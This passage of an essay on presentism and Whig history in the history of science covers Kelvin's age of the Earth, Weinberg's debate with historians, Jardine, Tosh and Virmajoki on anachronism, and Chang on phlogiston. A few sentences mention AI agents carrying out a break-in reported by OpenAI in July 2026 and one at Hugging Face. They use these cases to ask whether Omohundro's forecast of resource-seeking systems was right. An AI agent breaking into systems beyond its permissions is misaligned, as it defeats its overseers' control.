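Kelvin's other numbers don't explain the error either. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter wrote in American Scientist (2007) that his method still gives an age of only 24 to 96 million years with the best modern values. The mistake was in the model, as John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out in 1895. If the deep interior flows, it keeps carrying heat to the base of a thin solid lid, so the temperature gradient near the surface can stay steep for far longer. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measurements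 fit any age up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin had considered a liquid interior in 1862 and rejected it. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about a fifth when it freezes, so any early crust would have cracked and sunk until the globe was more or less solid. He had also worked out that the Earth as a whole must be more rigid than glass. Perry answered that rock could be rigid from day to day and still flow over a billion years. He compared it to cobbler's wax because Kelvin liked to demonstrate that bullets placed on this apparently solid wax sink through it within a year. In his reply, reprinted as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin treated Perry's case as resting mainly on the claim that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, which he denied. Perry had suggested this, but his argument about flow didn't depend on it.

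According to American Scientist, adding radioactivity to Kelvin's model barely changes his estimate of the Earth's age. Radioactive decay supplies about half the heat now leaving the Earth, but it takes place throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring up heat only from the top 100 kilometres or so. Most people who know the story nevertheless think Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity. The physicist Ernest Rutherford helped to spread this version after a lecture in 1904, with Kelvin in the audience, in which he presented radium as the new source of heat.

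### What a history without verdicts leaves out

A historian who declines to say who was right can still report all the arguments accurately, but readers who learn about the starting temperature, Perry's letters and the geologists' protests will not be able to tell which of them mattered. Perry and the geologists both rejected Kelvin's figure, but Perry had found the faulty assumption, while the geologists' own estimates were often at least as bad as Kelvin's. Readers who already believe the story about radioactivity will also keep believing it.

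Judging past science by present knowledge also raises new historical questions, such as why so few people took notice of Perry if he was right. The three geophysicists suggested that he revered Kelvin too much to press the point. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted that they couldn't follow his argument, and geologists took it as proof that their intuition was more reliable than simple physics.

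A historian can accept all of this without condemning Kelvin for what he wrote in 1862, when nobody had made Perry's objection. Kelvin's response in 1895 is easier to criticise because the objection was in print by then. The historian knows from present-day geophysics that Perry was right, and from the letters that Kelvin had the chance to consider Perry's argument.

### Hall and Mayr

A. Rupert Hall, a former student of Butterfield's, defended a kind of Whig history in his 1983 article "On Whiggism". Alvargonzález quotes him at length in *Is the History of Science Essentially Whiggish?* (2013). Hall thought the most obvious historical question was how we arrived at our present condition. He believed that answering it required what he called linear history, which follows a subject forward in time, and that linear history required some Whiggism. He expected such histories to meet the same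 standards of evidence as any other kind.

Hall also doubted Butterfield's remedy of ever more detailed research. Butterfield had compared such research to looking through a microscope, and Hall pointed out that a microscope shows less of the specimen as magnification increases. Historians can't select at random, so they need some pattern to select by.

This defence rests on an argument from scientific progress, which Alvargonzález sets out more fully. He allows talk of progress only on a stated measure, since cars can become faster and less safe at the same time. Tycho Brahe and Kepler, for example, clearly improved on Ptolemy's accuracy. Alvargonzález also denies that such progress consists only of scientists persuading one another, because theories sometimes pass tests that nobody could have carried out when they were new. Physicists confirmed some of Einstein's predictions with technology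 that did not exist in 1915. If later science is better on a stated measure, historians can use it to judge how earlier science did on that measure. The argument doesn't show that people at the time cared about the measure, or that nothing was lost as science progressed.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had a similar view of progress. In *When is Historiography Whiggish?* (1990), he argued that Butterfield should never have applied the political term "Whig" to science, because successive theories about the same problem build on one another, while successive governments often have opposite aims. He defended "developmental history", which traces an idea from its origin to the present. He thought most of the faults that critics called Whiggish, such as national bias or false claims of priority, were ordinary bad history. He kept the word for unfair judgements made with hindsight, such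 as blaming the French naturalist Lamarck for believing that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, when nobody seriously challenged that belief until 1883.

Mayr also defended selective history. He admired the historian Arthur Lovejoy's study of the "great chain of being", which followed that single idea from antiquity to the eighteenth century and ignored almost everything else. He said that the critics of Whig history had yet to produce one case in which neglecting a blind alley had led to a misinterpretation.

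Mayr's own book on the history of biology had drawn several such critics. Peter Bowler accused him of ignoring the many non-Darwinian theories of evolution in the late nineteenth century. Mayr answered that he had given them almost fifty pages, and that their main effect on modern biology had been to delay it. He conceded that they had an "overwhelming influence" on anthropology, sociology and psychology, but he didn't think a developmental history had to cover that influence. This is a fair defence of a book about where modern biology came from, but it would not excuse the same omission in a book about what educated people in 1890 understood by evolution.

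Mayr's challenge about blind alleys is harder to defend, as one of his own examples shows. The preformationists believed that an embryo grows from a form already present in the egg or sperm. They were wrong, but Mayr said they were getting at an idea that biologists later revived as the genetic programme, and he considered it a falsification to leave out the correct parts of a mistaken theory. A developmental historian writing before that revival could not have recognised the correct part, and would have had good reason to skip the preformationists.

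### Weinberg's case for saying who was right

The physicist Steven Weinberg made the boldest claims for present knowledge in his book *To Explain the World* (2015). He wrote that he would come close to "judging the past by the standards of the present", in a passage quoted in Shells and Pebbles' *Weinberg, Whiggism, and the World in History of Science* (2015). The science writer Philip Ball called Weinberg's view of history narrow and presentist in *How to Do History (and How Not to)* (2015). Weinberg defended himself that December in an essay in The New York Review of Books.

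Weinberg argued that there is no right and wrong in the history of art, nor in his view in the history of religion, and that people can argue about politics, but that we can say with complete confidence that Copernicus was right about the solar system and the followers of Ptolemy were wrong. He found support in Butterfield, who had admitted that if morality were an absolute system, binding at all times and places, the historian would have to watch people gradually discover it. Butterfield didn't think history revealed any such moral order, but he did believe in laws of nature that hold everywhere. By Butterfield's own reasoning, then, a historian of physics may tell the story of how people discovered those laws. The argument works, but it justifies only a story of discovery, not sorting people into heroes and obstacles. Weinberg also rejected such sorting, and said that present standards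 should apply to ideas and practices, not to individuals.

Weinberg cared more about how people had learned to investigate the world than about how many correct answers they had reached. Democritus said around 400 BC that matter consists of atoms, but no surviving fragment of his work mentions an observation that might suggest it, and Weinberg gave him no credit for scientific method. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move but right to demand that a theory match the observations in detail. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face can't show whether Omohundro reasoned well in 2008, even if it shows that he guessed correctly.

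Weinberg disagreed most sharply with the historian David Lindberg, who thought it unfair and pointless to judge Aristotle by how far he anticipated modern science, as though Aristotle had been trying to answer our questions. Weinberg called this nonsense. He wrote that science tries to understand the world, and that some questions, such as "What is the purpose of the moon?", lead away from that. Others are good questions that people ask too early. For example, nobody could make progress on what the world is made of until chemists could measure weights accurately, at the end of the eighteenth century.

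Weinberg and Lindberg were partly answering different questions. Weinberg wanted to know how good Aristotle's physics was, which modern physics can help to judge, while Lindberg wanted to know how well Aristotle had dealt with the problems of his own day. Understanding why intelligent people accepted Aristotle's physics for so long requires Lindberg's answer as well.

### The historians reply

In March 2016 more than 500 people came to hear Weinberg debate his book with historians at a physics conference in Baltimore. According to a report by Robert Crease, the historian David Wootton agreed with Weinberg that scientific progress is real and that historians have to write about it. But Wootton thought Weinberg underestimated how different the past was. Copernicus never used the word "system", so it was anachronistic to say he had explained the solar system. Early theories of electromagnetism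 also relied heavily on the ether, an invisible medium that physicists later abandoned. Wootton said Whig history makes science look like steady accumulation when it is periodically "revolutionary and destructive".

Weinberg joked that he felt like someone summoned before a magistrate who finds that the charge is only a broken rear light. This is a fair answer to the complaint about "system", which a sentence of explanation would fix. It doesn't answer the complaint about the ether, because a historian who mentions only the parts of electromagnetic theory that survived can't explain how physicists arrived at them.

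Weinberg had suggested that Copernicus was guided by a sense of beauty. Jamil Ragep, a historian of Islamic science, said that Copernicus had wanted to get rid of the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy used to make the planets' speeds come out right, and that this problem had nothing to do with putting the sun in the middle. Weinberg granted that Islamic astronomers had influenced Copernicus but said he was interested in how progress happens, and that Galileo hadn't worried about the equant. That may be true of Galileo, but it doesn't explain Copernicus's motives. Modern astronomy can confirm that Copernicus was right about the sun, but it doesn't show why he put it in the middle.

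Another historian, Will Thomas, objected to treating Newton as the model for all later science. He said that chemists who tried to imitate Newton had failed, and that chemistry and physiology had to break away from Newtonian principles.

### Is present science settled enough?

Hull, Mayr and Weinberg all assumed that present science is reliable enough to judge the past by. Arthur Silverstein, an emeritus professor at Johns Hopkins Medical School, challenged this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in February 2016. His example was the German scientist Paul Ehrlich's theory that cells make antibodies spontaneously, carry them on their surfaces, and produce more of an antibody when it meets the germ or toxin it fits. Researchers later found that animals could make antibodies even against synthetic chemicals. This seemed to require far more kinds of antibody than cells could have ready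 in advance, so scientists turned to theories in which the foreign substance determines how the body builds each antibody.

Silverstein wrote that from the 1920s to the 1960s, any historian who judged Ehrlich by the science of the day would have declared him wrong. Then the Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed a theory that Silverstein considered substantially the same as Ehrlich's, and it became accepted. This is also the kind of case Mayr had asked for, a supposed blind alley that historians would have been wrong to neglect.

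Weinberg replied that some judgements won't change. Since chemists gave up phlogiston and physicists gave up caloric, an imaginary fluid of heat, he knew of no generally accepted theory in the exact sciences that had turned out to be "simply wrong". Einstein showed that Newton's theory was an approximation and explained why it works as well as it does, but this did not make Descartes's theory more credible. Weinberg didn't answer the point about Ehrlich, and his restriction to "exact sciences" may exclude immunology. The ether is a difficult case for him even within physics. When physicists gave it up, they could keep the equations of electromagnetism, but they had been wrong about what the equations described. Chang goes further, objecting that the winners of past disputes were often wrong too.

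Silverstein had also mentioned Kelvin, but Weinberg argued that Kelvin was not a counterexample because geologists and biologists had never accepted his results. England, Molnar and Richter, in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007), likewise describe the geologists' opposition as virtually unanimous. But the geologists' estimates moved a long way towards Kelvin's. The British geologist Archibald Geikie (1902) put the age of the oldest layered rocks at probably not much less than 100 million years, close to Kelvin's 1862 figure. By then Kelvin had lowered his estimate to about 20 million years, so a geologist could reject it and still be wrong by a factor of more than forty.

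Weinberg added that Kelvin didn't know about the nuclear reactions that replenish the heat of the Earth and the sun. That explains Kelvin's mistake about the sun, but for the Earth it repeats the old story about radioactivity, which the three geophysicists had corrected nine years earlier. Weinberg was still right that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low, and no future discovery is likely to change that.

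Present science is therefore a safe standard for well-tested facts, such as the Earth's orbit or its rough age, and for comparisons on a stated measure, such as the accuracy of Kepler and Ptolemy. It is less safe for explaining why an old theory failed, since scientists may repeat a convenient story for a century without checking it. It is least safe where a field's main question is still open, as it was for antibodies in 1940. Alvargonzález accepts a similar limit. He thinks everyone can agree about progress between large and distant events, but not about the latest results in a science still taking shape, and he finds the whole idea of progress problematic in the social sciences.

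The study of deep learning is a young science of this kind. A historian of AI safety can rely on facts such as the transformer dating from 2017, or OpenAI reporting a break-in by its agents in July 2026. Theories about why such agents behave as they do, or whether powerful systems in general will seek resources, are much less secure. A historian who uses one of these theories to judge Omohundro's paper may be in the same position as someone who judged Ehrlich in 1940.

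## Jardine, Tosh and Loison on which anachronisms do harm

David Wootton objected to Weinberg's word "system" as a conceptual anachronism and to histories of steady accumulation as Whig history. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but a historian can commit either fault without the other.

A history of the Black Death, the epidemic that reached Europe in 1347, could avoid all modern concepts and still present the past as progress towards germ theory. The historian might quote, in the original Latin, every writer who thought the disease passed from person to person, ending with Girolamo Fracastoro, an Italian doctor who wrote in 1546 about "seeds" of contagion, and leave out everyone who blamed the planets or corrupted air. Another historian might write that the bacterium *Yersinia pestis* killed a third or more of the people of Europe. Nobody knew about this bacterium until 1894, but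 the sentence doesn't present anyone in 1348 as being on the way to discovering it.

An essayist in Shells and Pebbles noticed that Weinberg commented on everything in the past as a present-day physicist, but tried not to attribute intentions to Aristotle that Aristotle couldn't have had. Weinberg discussed Aristotle's failures at length to show how hard modern science had been to discover, since nobody in ancient Greece could know what they were missing.

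### Jardine's test

In "Uses and Abuses of Anachronism in the History of the Sciences" (2000), Jardine asked when historians may describe past work in terms that the people who did it lacked. The usual advice was to keep to "actors' categories", the concepts that people at the time used explicitly. Jardine thought this too narrow, because people leave much of what defines their society unstated. A category may be implicit in their tools, training and institutions before anyone names it.

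Jardine borrowed a test from the philosopher Peter Winch. Historians may use a category that people at the time lacked, as long as it doesn't conflict with everything the work could have meant in that society. To apply the test, they have to find out what the category presupposes and whether those conditions existed. On Jardine's account, biology needed a research programme that combined the study of how living things function with the study of their form, as well as institutions such as laboratories and hands-on teaching. Where researchers already had these, a historian can call their work biology even if they called it something else. Calling Aristotle a biologist is a harmful anachronism because, as Bouterse explains, the notion of biology is so bound up with particular institutions that it would almost certainly mislead readers about classical Greece.

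Jardine admitted that historians usually discover what a discipline presupposes while they are investigating when it began, so they can't list the conditions first and then check the records against them. This leaves room for disagreement, as in a case Bouterse describes. In 1988 the historian Andrew Cunningham argued that nobody before the late eighteenth century could have been a scientist. He held that science is like a game, which people can't play without knowing that they are playing, and that earlier natural philosophers believed they were learning about God through nature. Peter Dear replied that natural philosophy was not always about God and that nineteenth-century science sometimes was. Cunningham accused his opponents of being unable to get out of the present, but his own definition of science was also modern. Bouterse concluded that the two men's real disagreement was about what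 "science" means and what people in the past had done.

Jardine requires a term to fit the society it describes, whereas Chang also considers what present readers already believe. He thinks calling a sixteenth-century alchemist a scientist does more good than harm, because readers otherwise tend to imagine a mystic. A term chosen to correct one false impression can create another, so a historian who follows Chang would still have to explain how alchemists differed from scientists.

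Words that survive from the past with a changed meaning cause particular trouble. *Neither/nor* discusses the sentence "The Ancient Greeks wrongly believed the sun was a planet." The Greek word meant a wandering star, a body that moved relative to the fixed stars, so the Greeks were right to call the sun one. But most Greek astronomers also believed that the sun travelled round a motionless Earth, which was false whatever they called the sun.

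Jardine relaxed his rule for explaining actions, as opposed to describing them. In a 2004 paper, he allowed historians to say that people had acted from class interest without realising it, as long as the historians also explained why those people had not realised it. This seems to break his test of 2000 if nobody in the society would have recognised such a motive. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the test applies only to what people took themselves to be doing. But Jardine still held that historians should not explain actions by economic interests, for example, in a society where such interests did not yet exist.

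In 2003 Jardine wrote that the vicious kind of conceptual anachronism, which makes nonsense of what people did, was rare in recent work by professional historians of science. He was more worried that they had given up useful knowledge to avoid it.

### What a complete ban would rule out

Some historians had suggested never using facts unknown to the people they studied. Jardine's examples of such facts included diagnoses of past diseases and calculations of where the planets had been on a given night. He answered that this rule would exclude nearly all source criticism, the work of finding out where a document came from and whether to trust it. The Vinland Map, for example, shows part of North America and was supposedly drawn in the fifteenth century. In 2021 Yale University, which owns the map, announced that it was a fake, because the ink contains a titanium compound that manufacturers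 first used in the 1920s. No fifteenth-century mapmaker could have known this, so a historian who followed the rule would have to ignore it and keep treating the map as genuine.

The ban would also prevent historians from explaining any change. To explain a change, they have to pick out the circumstances that helped produce it, and they can do that only if they know what the result was.

Later knowledge can even help historians understand the point of view of people who didn't have it. In the 1580s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe claimed to have observed the parallax of Mars, a small shift in its apparent position when seen from different places. Modern calculations show that the shift was too small for his instruments to detect. A historian who knows this has to ask how Tycho came to believe he had seen it, a question that wouldn't arise if the historian took him at his word. Jardine approved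 of using modern astronomy in this way, since it doesn't attribute modern knowledge to Tycho.

### Tosh on knowing what came next

Nick Tosh went further in *Anachronism and retrospective explanation* (2003), defending historians' right to use their knowledge of the remote consequences of past actions. Historians do this even in ordinary sentences, such as the philosopher Arthur Danto's example "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which is true although nobody could have said it in 1618.

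Tosh thought the history of science depended on such knowledge for its unity as a discipline. Historians can find their subject by starting from modern science and looking for the earlier activities that helped to bring it about. They can't find it by looking for people who called themselves scientists, because the word dates only from the 1830s. In a passage that Virmajoki quotes, Tosh called the earlier activities a "causal backbone", which would hold the subject together even if historians of science studied other things as well.

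This is a better answer to Laslett's doubts about seventeenth-century science than Guerlac's. Tosh could share those doubts and still write the history of science, just as a history of birds can include ancestors that were not birds. He needs only to show that what people did in the seventeenth century led to what scientists do now.

Tosh also claimed that this way of choosing a subject had very little effect on how historians then studied it. A historian may choose Johannes Kepler because his laws of planetary motion led to Newton's physics, and then study his horoscopes with equal care. Tosh is right that choosing Kepler for his laws doesn't force anyone to misread him. But Wilson and Ashplant's argument about how historians' questions affect which evidence they select suggests that the choice matters more than Tosh claimed. A historian interested in the laws must make a deliberate effort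 to read the horoscopes, and many won't.

Tosh has also compared present-centred historians with novelists who draw attention to themselves in the middle of a novel. The blog post *is it post modern to be present centred* (2015) replied that such novelists jump from a fictional world into the real one, while historians only move between past and present. Its author thought that how historians use their knowledge of present-day science matters more than whether they have it.

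### Virmajoki's causal presentism

Virmajoki turned Tosh's idea of a backbone into a definition. He began with a difficulty for historians who describe each age only in its own terms. If Greek astronomy, alchemy and genetics each need their own concepts, nothing shows that they belong to the history of one thing. Some historians have accepted this and now write a "history of knowledge", which also covers what people knew in workshops and households.

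Virmajoki's solution was to trace what caused the practices that our society now treats as scientific to develop as they did. On this view, the history of science consists of those causes, whether or not they were scientific themselves. For example, the historian John Krige studied how physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, came to announce that they had discovered a particle called the W boson. The causes included personal trust between the people involved, their equipment, and the political pressures that come with expensive research.

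This approach gives historians a test for distorted accounts. Someone who says that Darwin's readers accepted his theory because it was obviously true gets the causes wrong, since people disputed Darwin's evidence and even his moral standing. To get the causes right, a historian must find out how people thought at the time, because their beliefs helped cause what they did. Virmajoki thus supports part of Kuhn's advice with a different argument.

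He also denied that causal presentism favours people who turned out to be right. Historians should trace influence, and influential people have often been wrong. John Perry, by contrast, was right about Kelvin's error but had little influence. A historian who judges by present geophysics will give him a large part in the story, while one who traces causes may give him a small one.

A referee objected that people could learn a lot about science from an alien civilisation that had developed it independently. Virmajoki agreed, but said that studying the aliens wouldn't be history. He took the same view of human projects that died out without affecting present science. They may be worth studying, but they don't belong to the history of science if historians want to explain how science came to be as it is. In *How to Approach History of Science Objectively?*, a shorter version of his argument,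 he contrasted causal presentism with "loose and questionable comparisons" between past and present.

Virmajoki said that his approach gives historians objective criteria and stops them from picking whatever subjects they like. That is too strong, because historians can settle objectively whether one event influenced another but still have to choose which influences to write about. The causes of modern physics include the price of paper and the marriages of Newton's grandparents, and historians choose among such causes partly by asking what present readers want explained. Virmajoki also accepted that a society might change its mind about which practices are scientific, which would make different parts of the past relevant.

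### Bachelard and Canguilhem

French philosophers had been arguing for decades that historians of science should judge the past. According to *A Systematic View on the Use of History for Current Debates*, Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem wanted a normative history, one that applies standards to what it describes, but sociologists know their ideas mainly through Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu.

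Bachelard divided the scientific past into lapsed history, which present science has rejected, and sanctioned history, which it still accepts. One person's work could contain both. In the eighteenth century, chemists measured how much heat it takes to warm different substances by the same amount, and many thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Bachelard placed the idea of caloric in lapsed history and the measurements in sanctioned history, because they had produced the concept of specific heat, which physicists still use.

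This sorting resembles the kind Butterfield condemned, but Bachelard did not see science as growing steadily towards the present. He thought scientists advanced by breaking with earlier ways of thinking, which had often been obstacles. He also expected historians to redo the sorting whenever science changed. His method still has a serious disadvantage. Historians who call caloric lapsed report what physicists now think of it, but don't explain why it once helped chemists make good measurements.

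Canguilhem, who succeeded Bachelard at the Sorbonne in 1955, attacked historians' habit of searching for precursors. A precursor is someone who supposedly went part of the way along a road that someone else later finished, and Canguilhem complained that historians seldom check whether it was the same road. They move an idea from the theory that gave it its meaning into a later one, as if the idea stayed the same. If ideas could be moved unchanged, he argued, science would have no real history, because its ideas would exist outside time and people would merely come across them sooner or later.

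Canguilhem's best-known example was the reflex, such as a hand jerking back from a hot stove. Nineteenth-century physiologists credited the concept to Descartes because he had described animal bodies as machines. In a 1955 book, Canguilhem found no reflex in Descartes's account. Descartes thought that the incoming signal was a tug on a thread and the outgoing signal was a flow of fluid from the brain to the muscles, so nothing was reflected back. Canguilhem found the idea of reflection in the work of Thomas Willis, an English doctor who compared what moved along the nerves to light.

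The example shows that a precursor claim can hide large differences between ideas, and disputes over who first had an idea in machine learning raise the same question of what counts as the same idea. But Canguilhem had to use a later concept of the reflex to decide that Willis had it and Descartes didn't. Chimisso (2003) criticized his treatment of history and asked where the standard in his normative history came from, but she thought philosophers and historians should copy his practice of studying how scientific concepts form "from below".

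### Loison's forms of presentism

Laurent Loison tried to organize these arguments in "Forms of Presentism in the History of Science" (2016). He distinguished four common forms of presentism and, as Chang reports, added one of his own that builds on Canguilhem.

The first, empirical presentism, means using present knowledge to reconstruct what happened. Virmajoki considers this unavoidable, because historians have only the present picture of how the world works. But present knowledge may be mistaken. From the 1980s several scholars argued that the Black Death had not been plague, and suggested anthrax or an unknown virus. In 2011 geneticists published the genome of *Yersinia pestis* recovered from a London cemetery for victims of the epidemic, so a historian who had relied on those scholars in 2002 would have blamed the wrong disease.

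Descriptive presentism means putting past ideas into terms that present readers can understand, by comparison or translation. Loison thought that most of the faults Wilson and Ashplant found in present-centred history belonged to descriptive presentism, because a translation can attribute to people ideas they never had. The risk varies between subjects. Guicciardini (2021), in *Anachronism(s) in the history of mathematics*, accepted that historians can translate old mathematics more successfully than old medicine or chemistry, because mathematics has changed less. But he still wanted them to notice differences. He quoted Christine Proust on Mesopotamian clay tablets, whose numbers, areas and quadratic problems look familiar until the reader examines them closely.

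In causal-narrative presentism, historians trace how the past led to the present, as Tosh and Virmajoki recommend. This doesn't require them to translate anybody's ideas into modern ones, but it may make the outcome look like a destination, especially if they mention alternatives only when those alternatives fail. Virmajoki answers that a cause is something that made a difference, so a good causal account should also say what would have happened without it. Historians can seldom be sure of that, but asking the question makes it harder to write as though science could have developed in only one way.

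Normative presentism means judging past science by the standards of present science. Its weakness, as Silverstein's example of Ehrlich shows, is that those standards can change. Historians who treat the present as the final standard also can't use the past to see that present science has gone wrong.

Loison called his own version critical presentism. Historians still use present science to judge past science, but they remember that scientists may later reject what they accept today. They can then also use the past to question the present. This avoids the complacency of normative presentism, but it doesn't tell historians which parts of present science to doubt. A historian who doubted all of it equally would have no standard for judging past science, so a critical presentist still needs a way to separate well-tested facts from current opinion.

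### Diagnosing the Black Death

Most of these authors would let a historian say that *Yersinia pestis* caused the Black Death. Jardine listed diagnosis among the things historians should be free to do, and he thought modern epidemiology could help them reconstruct the horrors people had faced. A historian who knows how quickly plague kills and how many people it infects can better understand why survivors abandoned their relatives.

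Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, objected to scientists' diagnosis that the pharaoh Ramses II died of tuberculosis. He compared it to saying that a machine gun had killed Ramses, since Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacillus only in 1882. Bouterse's discussion of anachronism suggests a reply, using the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of interactive kinds, which are categories that change the people or things they describe. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may be one. People with the diagnosis know about it, and schools and doctors treat them accordingly, so their behaviour might not take the same form in a society without the category. Machine guns likewise can't exist before someone has the idea of making them. But bacteria don't react to what people call them, and Bouterse sees no reason to exclude such things from histories unless someone can show that they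 too depend on our concepts.

In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from places with plague spend a month outside the city before entering. Calling this a "quarantine" passes Jardine's test, even though the word came into use later, because the citizens did mean to keep disease out. Saying that they were trying to stop the transmission of a bacterium would fail the test, because that isn't what they thought they were doing.

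The diagnosis of plague also does not explain everything that happened. In February 1349, before the plague had reached Strasbourg, a mob murdered the city's Jews, whom many people accused of poisoning wells. Historians have pointed out that the killings cancelled debts owed to Jewish lenders, and Jardine's 2004 rule would allow debt as an explanation. But the historian would also have to explain why people who gained from the murders could believe they were acting against poisoners.

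The authors disagree most over what a history of science should include. In October 1348 the medical faculty of Paris reported to the king that a conjunction of Saturn, Jupiter and Mars had corrupted the air. Bachelard would have classed this report as lapsed history. Tosh could include it, since he did not limit the history of science to the ancestors of modern science. Virmajoki would first ask whether it had influenced anything that matters to science now, and would leave it out of the history of science if it hadn't. That may be reasonable in a history of how epidemiology began, but a history of medicine in 1348 would then omit what some of the most learned doctors in Europe told their king about the epidemic.

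## Chang on phlogiston and ideas abandoned too soon

Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, thinks some of the abandoned lines of research that Virmajoki would leave out deserve more attention, because scientists can give up good ideas along with bad ones. His main example, set out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released.

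### Two theories of burning

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the name "phlogiston" from a Greek word for combustible. According to the theory, wood burns because it is rich in phlogiston, which escapes in the fire. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. Metals also contain phlogiston, which makes them shiny. When a chemist roasts a metal, the phlogiston leaves and a dull powder called a calx remains. Heating the calx with charcoal, which has plenty of phlogiston, turns it back into metal.

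The difficulty was that a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. In 1772 Lavoisier began to suspect that a roasting metal takes something in from the air. He later named this substance oxygen, meaning "acid-former". In his theory a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away. Like the phlogiston theorists, Lavoisier relied on an invisible substance to explain the heat of a fire. He supposed that oxygen gas contains caloric, a weightless fluid of heat that burning releases.

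The extra weight did not end belief in phlogiston. Most of the theory's defenders came to agree that a metal absorbs something as it roasts, but held that it also gives off phlogiston at the same time.

### One experiment described twice

In 1783 Priestley put lead calx in a vessel of "inflammable air" (now called hydrogen) over water and heated the calx with a large burning lens. It turned into lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. Priestley believed at the time that inflammable air was pure phlogiston, so the calx seemed to have absorbed phlogiston and become a metal.

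Lavoisier found another explanation by drawing on the work of the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air (oxygen) and obtained water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases, so oxygen in Priestley's vessel must have left the calx and joined the hydrogen to make water, which Priestley had missed. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury instead of water and found the water.

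He did not change sides. He adopted a new version of the phlogiston theory from Cavendish, who thought that water was an element and that both gases were forms of it. Inflammable air was water with extra phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air was water that lacked phlogiston. When the two combined, the surplus made up for the shortage and left plain water. The two chemists would have described Priestley's experiment like this:

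| | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | an element | a compound containing phlogiston |
| Lead calx | lead plus oxygen | lead without its phlogiston, plus water |
| Inflammable air | hydrogen | water plus phlogiston |
| What happens | oxygen leaves the calx and joins the hydrogen | phlogiston leaves the gas and joins the lead |
| Result | lead, and newly made water | lead, and water from both the calx and the gas |

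Cavendish remarked in 1784 that adding dephlogisticated air to something "comes to the same thing" as taking away its phlogiston and adding water. The weights also fit both descriptions if phlogiston weighs next to nothing, because the added water explains why a metal gains weight when it becomes a calx. He thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest", and he kept to phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well.

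The two theories still differed about what the world contains. In modern chemistry, as in Lavoisier's, lead is an element and water is a compound, but Priestley's experiment alone could not have shown this.

### What Lavoisier got wrong

Chang complained that historians and philosophers treat every failure of the phlogiston theory as decisive and forget to ask how well Lavoisier's theory did.

Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen. Chemists could not extract any from muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid), which contains none, but he was so sure they would one day succeed that he listed the "muriatic radical", the acid minus its supposed oxygen, among the elements. His belief also led him to expect that burning hydrogen would produce an acid. He tried to make this acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, but failed both times and did not notice that the burning produced water.

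Lavoisier's theory of combustion required oxygen gas, because the heat was supposed to come out of the gas. Gunpowder burns well without air, using oxygen in the solid powder, an objection Claude-Louis Berthollet raised before he became Lavoisier's ally. Chemists later found that some substances also burn in chlorine. The first chapter of Lavoisier's 1789 textbook is about caloric, a supposed substance of heat that does not exist.

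Chang thought the best argument on the other side came from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Musgrave held that a theory deserves support while it keeps making successful new predictions, and that after 1783 only Lavoisier's did. One of his examples was Lavoisier's prediction that iron left in water would rust and give off hydrogen, since water contains oxygen. Chang answered that Cavendish's theory gives the same prediction, because in that theory the iron passes its phlogiston to the water, and water with extra phlogiston is inflammable air (hydrogen). He also pointed out that Lavoisier had not predicted that burning hydrogen would make water, and had worked out his account of water to fit Cavendish's result.

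This is a good reply to Musgrave. It shows that the predictions did not distinguish Lavoisier's theory from Cavendish's, though it doesn't show that every other phlogiston theory predicted the results equally well. In the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan's version, the same two gases made water at one temperature and "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) at another. Chang agreed that this version had become convoluted, and Kirwan gave it up in 1791.

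### Phlogiston and the consistent Whig

Chang developed his case in the book *Is Water H2O?* (2012). *The Tory Interpretation of History* (2014), a long review of the book by the Princeton historian Michael Gordin, quotes Chang's earlier remark that a true Whig would honour phlogiston as "the precursor of free electrons". Physicists now explain the shine of metals by electrons moving freely through them, and chemists define oxidation as a loss of electrons. Lead loses electrons when it turns into calx and regains them when the calx turns back into lead. Replacing "phlogiston" with "electrons" in the old account gives something close to the modern one, which also covers burning in chlorine.

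Chang also thought phlogiston had expressed what is now called chemical potential energy, which coal holds before it burns. The Scottish geologist James Hutton had a similar complaint about the new chemistry. According to the SHiPS Resource Center, Hutton granted that the French chemists could analyse the weighable matter of burning coal very accurately, but thought they left its light and heat unexplained. Ball reports that Hutton imagined a phlogiston cycle in which plants take in sunlight and some of it ends up buried as coal.

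Electrons and energy are different things, and phlogiston can resemble both only because each comparison draws on different parts of the theory. Canguilhem's warning about precursors therefore applies. But Chang's remark was conditional on historians reading phlogiston as generously as they read Lavoisier. They have to overlook his errors about caloric and acids to credit him with the modern theory of combustion, and if they are as generous to phlogiston, they will find things to praise there too.

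This is why Chang distinguishes Whig history from triumphalism. A consistent Whig historian would criticize Lavoisier for caloric and credit the phlogiston chemists for asking about energy, while a triumphalist just praises the winner.

### How many chemists changed sides?

Chang suspected that philosophers had failed to explain the sudden conversion of European chemists to Lavoisier's chemistry because no such conversion had happened. In the usual story, nearly all of them converted within about twenty years, and the historian Larry Holmes wrote that everyone but Priestley eventually did. Chang collected the names of chemists who held out after Lavoisier's textbook of 1789.

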